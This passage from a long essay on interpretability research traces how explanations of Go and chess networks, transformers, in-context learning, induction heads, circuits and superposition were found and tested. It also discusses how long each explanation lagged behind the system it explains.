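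Seven years after the match with Lee, Du (2023) investigated how Leela Zero evaluates ladders in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*. She found that the network keeps some kinds of information in the same channels from layer to layer, which makes them easier to follow. She also identified a very small set of components with a causal role in evaluating ladders, but did not fully explain the steps the network takes.

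Such networks don't read ladders reliably either. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used 1,655,000 ladders from human games, with half the ladders ending in escape. The researchers froze the trained networks and added a small output that learned to predict each ladder's outcome. Their results agreed with the ELF OpenGo team's 2019 finding that programs like AlphaZero have trouble recognising ladders fully.

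### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, June 2024) provided strong evidence of how one of these networks chooses a move. The researchers studied a version of Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off, so that the policy network had to pick a move in a single calculation. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can interfere with one square at a time.

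The team started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on what it has computed about h4, where the rook will land two turns later.

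To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered the best move, such as adding a piece, and recorded the network's activity. They then reran the original puzzle, replaced the activity for one square in one layer with the recorded activity, and measured the effect on the winning move's log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In the tenth layer, replacing the activity for the square of the third move (h4 in this example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the first move's square and the altered one, replacing the activity for the most influential remaining square lowered them by only 0.55.

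One of the network's 360 attention heads, the units that carry information between squares, often linked the third move's square to the first's. The researchers set that connection, one of about 1.5 million attention values, to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this cut the log odds by over 1.5, a much larger effect than removing all of the head's other connections. A probe also predicted where the third move would land with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

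These interventions could easily have failed, and together they make a good case that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, tested only one line of play per puzzle, and acknowledged that they had no precise description of the algorithm. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work to several alternative lines and to positions up to seven moves ahead, and found that the behaviour varies greatly between positions.

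### Correct moves that later layers override

Finding an algorithm inside a network is not enough to predict what the network will output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final step to the activity of every earlier layer, to see which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In thousands of puzzles, including some simple checkmates, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the full network chose a different one.

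The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 such puzzles and still found signs of look-ahead. But the network's later layers gave more weight than earlier ones to the safety of the player's own king and less to attack, and 87 per cent of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the team shifted the activity of a late layer away from countering the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

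A general preference for safe moves is a plausible cause, since safe moves work well in most games. But the same shift also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so pushing the network towards aggressive moves may help with puzzles in general as well as recovering answers it had already computed. The team could not say how the network implements the preference. Still, someone who knew only about the look-ahead mechanism would have predicted the wrong move in all 8,648 cases.

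In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues tried to follow the computation through every layer of a newer Leela network. For each layer, they trained a simpler substitute that uses only a few features at a time. Three chess players rated the consistency of these features and of ordinary neurons without knowing which were which. The features averaged about 4 out of 5, compared with 2 for the neurons.

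Their main example is a position in which White's queen can capture a pawn on h7 and give checkmate at once. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture. The team made several changes to find out why:

| Change | Probability of the checkmate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Block information about the bishop supporting the queen | 23.4% |
| Copy the feature for a defending rook onto h7 | 9.3% |
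| Remove the feature for White's own pawn on g2 | 90.6% |
| Remove that pawn from the board | 91.7% |

The pawn on g2 has nothing to do with the checkmate. Lin and colleagues traced its influence to features concerned with defence, which fits the excessive caution that Sandmann and colleagues found in an older network. The agreement between the last two rows is impressive because one intervention changed the network and the other changed the board. But all of this concerns a single position. Some features remained uninterpretable, and the team's descriptions of several tactical features were right only about 70 per cent of the time.

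### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The 2021 study had looked for ideas that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked, and tried to teach them. They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity, and found it by comparing the line of play that the search preferred with one it rejected:

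minimise Σ|vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at each step

Here z⁺ is the network's activity for a position in the preferred line, and z⁻ is its activity for the matching position in the rejected line. The sum keeps v simple. The team discarded directions that also accounted for human games, and those that did not help another network learn to choose AlphaZero's moves. When they tested the method on known chess themes, strengthening the direction for a theme made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme. The earlier probes had not provided this kind of causal evidence.

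Four grandmasters then solved puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The test behind these percentages was small. Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles per round, so the fourth grandmaster's gain was one extra puzzle. All four together went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. Each round used different puzzles, which may have varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions. In 2023 the researchers wrote that their results "show" an improvement, but in the journal version Schut and colleagues (2025) wrote, more accurately, that the results "suggest" one.

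It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, and described one as roughly manoeuvring pieces across the whole board. A player might learn to anticipate AlphaZero's moves from examples, as an apprentice does, even if no one could state the principle. In the 2025 version, AlphaGo's move 37 was still the leading example of knowledge that only machines have.

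### Circular groups and the defeat of KataGo

Researchers found a weakness in one of these networks by training an opponent to beat it. KataGo, an open Go program trained largely by self-play, is far stronger than any human in normal games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent played poor Go by ordinary standards but won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

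The adversarial program's most effective attack got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then gradually surrounded it. KataGo kept evaluating the group as safe until it was too late to save it. The attack could succeed even when KataGo made ten million search steps per move. More search is of limited use because the same mistaken network evaluates each new position. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned to carry out the attack by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

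The claim that KataGo misjudges large circular groups is one of the better-tested behavioural explanations of any Go program. It predicts that a person can beat KataGo by creating such a group, and a person has done so. It also corrected the common assumption that a program that wins nearly every game must evaluate ordinary features of the board soundly.

Repairs have had limited success. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained version of the attack won 65 per cent of games against the network of December 2023. After the developers added more positions in February 2024, another version won 56 per cent against the network of May 2024, which used 65,536 search steps per move. Training on the attack evidently made the attack harder, but the new version used a larger ring of a different shape. The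 researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining and, separately, a different network design, but new attacks overcame both.

It is less certain why the networks make this mistake. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity for circular and other groups. In a comment on Du's ladder study, a reader proposed that the attack confuses the network about how many liberties the ring has, and pointed to a hypothesis about the mechanism. This is plausible because a convolutional network combines information only from neighbouring points. It would have to pass a count along the group from stone to stone, and in a ring the count could go all the way round and include the same liberties twice. But that would not readily explain why a network of a different design was also vulnerable. Neither the liberty hypothesis nor any rival has passed a test such as correcting the count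 inside the network and checking that KataGo then defends the ring.

### Dating the explanations

AlphaGo has been explained only to the extent that findings about its successors also apply to it. The cyclic attack works on several related Go programs, so AlphaGo probably had the same weakness, but outsiders could not check because they never had its weights. The chess results are less applicable because Leela Chess Zero plays a different game with a different type of network. Evidence that it looks ahead does not establish what AlphaGo's value network computed at move 37. The most detailed studies of 2025 and 2026 were all about chess, so explanations of Go programs have caught up less than the number of papers suggests.

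| Kind of explanation | What it covers | First serious test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | KataGo and related programs misjudge circular groups | 2022–23, games against the attack | Nearly 7 years after AlphaGo |
| Representational | Human chess concepts in AlphaZero | November 2021, probes with controls | About 4 years after AlphaZero |
| Mechanistic, partial | Components that evaluate ladders in Leela Zero | March 2023, causal tests | 7 years after AlphaGo |
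| Mechanistic, partial | Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero | June 2024, interventions on squares and connections | About 6½ years after AlphaZero |
| Mechanistic | How AlphaZero's network as a whole chooses moves | None | 9 years as of December 2026, open |
| Mechanistic | How AlphaGo's networks evaluated positions, including move 37 | None | More than 10½ years as of December 2026, open |

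## Transformers and learning from examples in the prompt

The chess networks that researchers have traced in most detail are transformers, and so are nearly all large language models. The design comes from machine translation. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) reported in *Attention Is All You Need* that their transformer, translating from English into German, scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a program's output matches human translations. That was more than two points above the best earlier systems.

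### Tokens, attention and the running total

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The 2017 system had one half for reading the original sentence and another for writing the translation. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series keep only a version of the writing half. They predict the next token, and each position can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones.

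Take the sentence "Anna fed the cat because it was hungry", with each word as one token. The list of numbers for "it" starts out with no information about cats. Attention heads supply such information by moving it between positions. From each position's list, a head calculates three shorter lists, a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query at the current position i with the key at every position j that it can draw on, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

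weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) · vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. Suppose that at "it", the scaled comparison gives 3 for "cat", 1 for "Anna" and 0 for each of the other four tokens, including "it" itself. "Cat" then gets 75 per cent of the weight, "Anna" 10 per cent and the others about 4 per cent each, so the head's output at "it" is mostly the value from "cat".

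Each layer has several heads working in parallel, eight in the original design, followed by a feed-forward part, a small network of ordinary neurons that processes every position separately. Neither part replaces the list of numbers at a position. Apart from some rescaling, each adds its output to what is already there:

x′ = x + outputs of the attention heads

x″ = x′ + output of the feed-forward part

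The list is therefore a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call it the residual stream, a term Naseem (2026) explains in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*. A head in layer 5 can use what a head in layer 2 added, and researchers needed this fact to explain how these models learn from a prompt.

### Whether attention weights explain anything

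Attention weights looked like a ready-made explanation because anyone can print them and see where each head takes its information from. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, and showed examples of heads that seemed to follow sentence structure.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues tested such impressions systematically in *What Does BERT Look At?* (June 2019). BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 and trained to fill in missing words. The version they studied has 144 attention heads. For each word in a set of newspaper sentences, they found the other word to which a head gave the most weight and compared that choice with linguists' grammatical annotations. For comparison, they recorded the best result from always guessing the word at some fixed distance.

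| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance guess |
|---|---|---|
| Article and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The first four rows are striking because nobody had taught BERT grammar. The last two qualify that result, since no single head captured grammar as a whole and some apparently skilful heads were barely better than pointing at the next word.

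A head that gives most of its weight to a verb's object may still contribute little to BERT's output. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to a marker that separates passages of text, yet they calculated that slightly changing this attention would barely change BERT's error. They suspect that heads give their weight to the marker when their function does not apply. The direct-object head, for example, gave most of its weight to the marker when processing words that were not nouns.

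Researchers were already debating more generally whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reasoned that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different output. In the networks they tested, the agreement was often weak, and they could frequently find quite different weights that left the output almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had picked the alternative weights separately for each input, without training a network that would produce them. They also argued that finding a second explanation does not make the first one wrong.

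The reply has a point, but its defense covers less than it seems to. Both teams worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and added a single layer of attention. Attention weights are even harder to interpret in a transformer. By the tenth layer, the running total at "cat" contains information from many other words, so a large weight on that position need not mean that the word "cat" matters. The weights accurately show where a head takes information from, but not what that information is or whether later layers use it.

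### GPT-3 and learning without training

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A prompt might contain "c.a/t = cat" and "h!o/u.s e = house", followed by "r/i.v!e r =". A model that continues with "river" has in some sense learned to delete the extra characters. Researchers call this few-shot learning when the prompt contains several examples.

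GPT-2 had shown the ability in 2019, but only weakly. In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, and made in-context learning their main subject. They invented some tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text, including these word puzzles:

| Task | Instruction only | One example | 100 examples |
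|---|---|---|---|
| Delete inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word with rotated letters | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Solve an easier anagram | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Solve a harder anagram | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse a backwards word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 also got every two-digit addition right and 80.2 per cent of three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of four-digit ones. It had not simply memorised the sums, since Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only 17. Accuracy depended heavily on the model's size, and a smaller version with 13 billion parameters got only about half of the two-digit sums right.

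Brown and colleagues could not say whether the model learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had already learned in training. They suspected that this varied by task, since the model had clearly learned translation in training but more likely learned the word puzzles from the prompt. They called understanding how few-shot learning works "an important unexplored direction for future work".

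### How two heads continue a pattern

Researchers found the first detailed mechanism in much smaller models. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an analysis of transformers with one or two layers and no feed-forward parts. In the two-layer models, they found pairs of attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, these heads raise the probability of B when A appears again.

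Suppose the text so far is "Marie Curie won twice. Marie", so A is "Marie" and B is "Curie". The table leaves out the full stop.

| Position | Token | Previous token, added by the head in layer 1 | Matches the current token, "Marie"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marie | none | No |
| 2 | Curie | Marie | Yes |
| 3 | won | Curie | No |
| 4 | twice | won | No |
| 5 | Marie | twice | No |

In the first layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight to the position just before the current one. At position 2, it records in the running total that the preceding token was "Marie". At position 5, the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "Marie", and its keys from the information about previous tokens. The only match is at position 2, so most of the weight goes there. The head then copies the token at that position, which raises the score for "Curie" as the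 next word.

The induction head can't do this alone, because the token "Curie" holds no information about what came before it until another head adds it, so a model with a single layer has no induction heads. The procedure also works for any A and B, including random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it doesn't rely on memorized word pairs. This is why researchers use random sequences to detect induction heads.

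Other arrangements can produce the same behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of heads in GPT-2 that look up the position of the earlier A and then move one place forward.

### The sudden change in training

Olsson and colleagues put forward a much broader hypothesis. They proposed that induction heads, including ones that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. To test it, they needed a measure that did not depend on a choice of tasks, so they compared how well a model predicts tokens early and late in a long text:

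in-context learning score = average loss at token 500 − average loss at token 50

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token. A score of −0.4 means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) followed 34 models through training, from single-layer ones to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training and then stayed level. Its score typically rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text, and induction heads formed in the same period. Single-layer models showed no abrupt improvement and formed no induction heads.

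The mistakes also changed. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs". We would expect this error from a mechanism that copies whatever followed the same word earlier.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause. Learning to use the output of one layer in another, for example, might make many mechanisms possible at once, with induction heads only the easiest to notice. Olsson and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and addressed it partly by changing the design of the network. They let each head mix the key at position j with the key before it:

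new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)

The value of s, between 0 and 1, is learned during training. With this change, a head can match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer, so induction should be possible in a single layer. As expected if induction heads cause the improvement, single-layer models now showed it, and two-layer models showed it sooner.

They also removed heads from small trained models more than 50,000 times. In models without feed-forward parts, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. They did not do this for the full-size models, for which they had at most 15 snapshots from training. Instead they showed that some heads in the largest model could do more than copy. One that met their definition of an induction head also linked words in a sentence to their translations. Another, given lines such as "July lion: 0" and "purple frog: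 2", put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These examples make the broad hypothesis plausible but don't show how much of in-context learning these heads account for.

The paper grades its own evidence, which is unusual and helpful:

| Claim | Small models without feed-forward parts | Small ordinary models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute something | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
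| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The "medium" rating for the last entry seems generous. Olsson and colleagues list among their unexplained findings that the score was nearly the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. But GPT-3 was notable because few-shot learning improved so much with size, so the score probably doesn't measure the ability people wanted explained.

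### Three other accounts

Other researchers started from the question that Brown and colleagues had left open, whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises it. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues took the second view in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). On their account, training teaches a model many possible tasks, and the examples in the prompt shift probability towards the ones that fit:

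p(answer | prompt) = Σ over tasks p(answer | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

The example "2 → 4" fits both doubling and squaring. A second example, "3 → 6", rules out squaring, so the model should continue "5 →" with 10. Xie and colleagues proved that in-context learning can arise this way for a simplified kind of artificial text. The small networks they trained on such text behaved accordingly.

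The opposing view is that the model runs a learning algorithm while it processes the prompt. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues showed that attention can carry out a step of the procedure that developers use for training. Suppose the task is to predict y as w · x, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, changes w to η · Σ yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a new input x is then:

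prediction = η · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · x)

This has the form of an attention head without the exponential step, where x is the query, each xᵢ is a key and each yᵢ is a value. With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, the result is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is double the input. Small transformers trained on such problems learned weights that closely matched this construction.

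But the construction only shows what attention can do, and the transformers had been trained only on regression. The sum above is the same in any order, but Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, pointed out that language models are sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt.

Experiments on real language models have found evidence both that examples in the prompt help a model recognize a task and that the model learns from them. Min, Lyu and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that the examples mainly identify the task. Wei and colleagues found in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) that large models followed systematically reversed labels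 that small ones largely ignored, so at least the large models were learning something from the prompt.

Neither the Bayesian nor the gradient-descent account identifies the parts of an ordinary language model that do the work. Function vectors came closer. Two groups, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues, reported them independently in October 2023. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. To find the heads that carry it, researchers run a model on many prompts for the same task and average each head's output. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, and insert the average into the model:

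function-vector score = p(right answer, shuffled prompt with the average inserted) − p(right answer, shuffled prompt)

If the score is high, the head's output contains information about the task that the model can use. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, and adding it to the running total can make a model perform the task without any useful examples. This intervention could easily have failed. However, it doesn't explain how the heads identify the task from the examples.

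### Which heads matter

By 2025, two kinds of attention head were candidates for the mechanism of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared them in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and 19 language tasks with ten examples in each prompt. They disabled heads of one kind at a time by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured how much accuracy dropped.

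Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. But many heads scored fairly high on both measures, so removing the top induction heads also removed some that carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test, this time keeping the top 2 per cent of heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models got larger.

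The two studies have largely consistent findings but use "in-context learning" to mean different things. Induction heads help a model predict text better as the text goes on, while function-vector heads matter more for doing a task from examples. GPT-3 became famous for doing tasks from examples, so the 2022 explanation does not cover what most people wanted explained.

However, the comparison somewhat favored function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt identified these heads by their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, and induction heads by where their attention goes in random text. This makes it less surprising that the function-vector heads affected such answers. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this problem by choosing the heads on some tasks and testing them on others. Their results are also limited to models no more than one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3.

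Induction heads may have had a larger role earlier in training. In one series of models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at around the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000. Many of them had started as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction heads may help models develop the more complex function-vector heads, but did not test this by blocking induction heads during training.

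Some tasks still depend on induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test with sequences of artificial tokens. When researchers set the output of every induction head to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did only somewhat better. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference. This is consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's findings, because predicting a sequence with recurring patterns is much closer to what induction heads do than, for example, naming a word's opposite.

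There is also no complete explanation of why training produces induction heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that they take longer to emerge when training sequences are longer. It also cites an earlier finding that in-context learning depends on items occurring in clusters, as words do in real text. Most of this theory concerns simplified transformers and artificial data.

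### A circuit for choosing a name

Another approach was to explain one narrow behaviour in a real language model as fully as possible. Wang, Variengien and colleagues attempted this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They gave GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, unfinished sentences such as "When Ruth and Omar left the office, Omar handed the keys to". The natural continuation is "Ruth", the indirect object.

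They traced the choice to 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "Omar" has already appeared, partly with the help of induction heads. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of a later group, the name movers, away from "Omar". The name movers then copy the name that is left. To test this account, the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages from similar sentences about different people, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name:

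preference = score for "Ruth" − score for "Omar"

The 26 heads retained 87 per cent of the full model's preference. This was the most detailed explanation of its time for a language model people had actually used, but there were reasons from the start to doubt that it was complete. The researchers left the feed-forward parts intact, so the test did not show that the heads could do the job alone. When they removed the name movers, backup heads that had previously contributed little took over much of the work. They also searched for the worst case and found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

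Later studies added to these doubts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Joseph Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the circuit's score depends heavily on apparently minor choices, such as whether researchers replace whole heads or single connections between them. Geng and colleagues later found results consistent with this when they compared rival circuits. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested sentences that mention both names twice. Discarding the repeated name should fail there, yet GPT-2 small still tended to choose correctly. The model reused the same heads with some extra connections, so the 2022 team had probably found the right parts but described the procedure too simply.

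### Which milestone to count from

The paper by Olsson and colleagues appeared on 8 March 2022, 57 months after the transformer and 22 months after GPT-3. The lag therefore differs by almost three years depending on which milestone is used. It is 37 months if counted from February 2019, when GPT-2 showed a weak ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

The longest of these figures, 57 months, is the hardest to defend. It starts in 2017, when the transformer improved translation, which induction heads in language models don't explain. The figure therefore measures how long the design had been available for study. GPT-3 is the better starting point, since it was the first system to learn a wide range of tasks from a prompt well enough to attract notice.

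The end date also depends on what in-context learning means. If it means better prediction later in a text, the explanation of March 2022 has held up for small models. If it means doing tasks from examples, the re-test of 2025 removed most of the support for that explanation in models with more than a billion parameters. Under this second definition, the first explanation that still holds is the partial one that function vectors provided in October 2023, 41 months after GPT-3. OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights, so, as with AlphaGo, outsiders had to study other models and assume that the findings apply to GPT-3.

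| Kind of explanation | What it covers | First serious test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | Grammatical relations that BERT's heads follow | June 2019, comparison with annotated sentences | 8 months after BERT |
| Mechanistic | Induction heads as the source of better prediction later in a text, in small models | March 2022, removed heads and altered designs | 57 months after the transformer, 22 after GPT-3 |
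| Mechanistic, partial | How GPT-2 small chooses between two names | November 2022, all other heads replaced | 45 months after GPT-2 |
| Mechanistic, partial | Heads that carry a task learned from examples | October 2023, function vectors inserted | 41 months after GPT-3 |
| Mechanistic | How GPT-3 works out a task from its prompt | None | 6½ years as of December 2026, open |

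## The dispute over neurons that respond to unrelated things

The best-explained circuits in language models consist mostly of attention heads. Researchers made less progress with the neurons in the feed-forward parts, largely because many of them are polysemantic, meaning they appear to respond to several unrelated things. Much of the field came to accept an explanation for such neurons that dated from 2020. In October 2026, one of the people who had helped establish that explanation said it was wrong.

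### The cat-and-car neuron

The standard example is unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Someone tracing how the network recognises cars can't treat this unit's activity as a sign of a car, because the photograph may show a cat. Researchers had explained the curve detectors by naming each unit and then reading the weights between them, but that method fails if a unit's name has to list unrelated objects.

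In 2019, Olah and Cammarata found a circuit that seemed to explain how units come to respond to unrelated things, and *Zoom In* presented it the following year. A unit that detected cars appeared to spread its signal over a set of units that detected dogs. Olah and colleagues inferred that the network was storing the car signal among the dog units to save space, and that later units could recover it.

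### Three features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis generalises this idea: a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Suppose a network has two neurons in which to store three features, a car, a dog and a ship. If it gives one neuron to the car and the other to the dog, it loses the ship. But it can also treat the two activations as coordinates in a plane, and store each feature as a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

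car = (1, 0)  dog = (−0.5, 0.87)  ship = (−0.5, −0.87)

To recover a feature, a later neuron multiplies the stored point by that feature's direction and replaces any negative result with zero.

| In the photograph | Stored point | Car | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ship | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
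| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when a photograph contains one feature but badly when it contains several. If each feature independently appears in 1 per cent of photographs, only about 1 per cent of the photographs with any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all photographs, the figure is 57 per cent. Superposition is therefore useful when features are rare. It also produces polysemantic neurons, such as the second neuron here, which has a positive activation for dogs and a negative one for ships. Neither "animals" nor "vehicles" would describe it well.

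Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial features and found that they did store features this way. The networks switched to superposition abruptly, and the stored features formed regular shapes, including triangles like the one above, pentagons and tetrahedra. Some networks could even compute with features stored this way. These results made the hypothesis much more credible, because ordinary training had produced superposition without anyone building it in. But *Toy Models of Superposition* also warns that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

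Polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition either, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, and two neurons with activations a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks use superposition, researchers have to recover the hidden directions before they can study anything else. A sparse autoencoder does this by rebuilding a model's activity x from a long list of candidate directions dₖ, using as few as possible at once:

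rebuilt x = Σ fₖ · dₖ

training loss = (distance between x and rebuilt x)² + λ · Σ fₖ

Each fₖ is zero or positive and gives the strength of one feature, and λ sets the penalty for using features. In the example, the dog is stored at (−0.5, 0.87). Describing that point along the two neurons' axes takes two features whose strengths total 1.37. A feature that points in the dog direction can describe it alone with strength 1, so training favours that feature.

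The alternative, reading neurons directly, looked hopeless at the time. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of GPT-2's neurons. By a generous standard, the descriptions worked for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, and Keller and Eisenmann report a close match (a correlation of at least 0.8) for just over 1,000. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer (*Towards Monosemanticity*). In 2024, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported applying the same approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and Gorton used autoencoders to split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic units into cleaner features. According to a July 2024 note in the Thread, superposition had been the field's most important open problem a year earlier, and there had been "very significant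 progress" since.

There were already doubts about how much of a model the features captured. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activity at a single layer, a language model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Loss recovery obscures this drop, because a reconstruction can score 90 per cent even if most of the training went into achieving the remaining 10 per cent.

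In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks such as detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Simple probes trained on the model's ordinary activity did better on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on autoencoder features. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and others on the team, described a move over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering to directly solving practical problems. The negative results are stronger evidence against autoencoders than against superposition, since a network could have overlapping features that autoencoders recover poorly.

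### Re-reading the old examples

Cammarata, by then at the AI company Goodfire, drew a more radical conclusion in October 2026. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that neurons were readable all along and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He calls it an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

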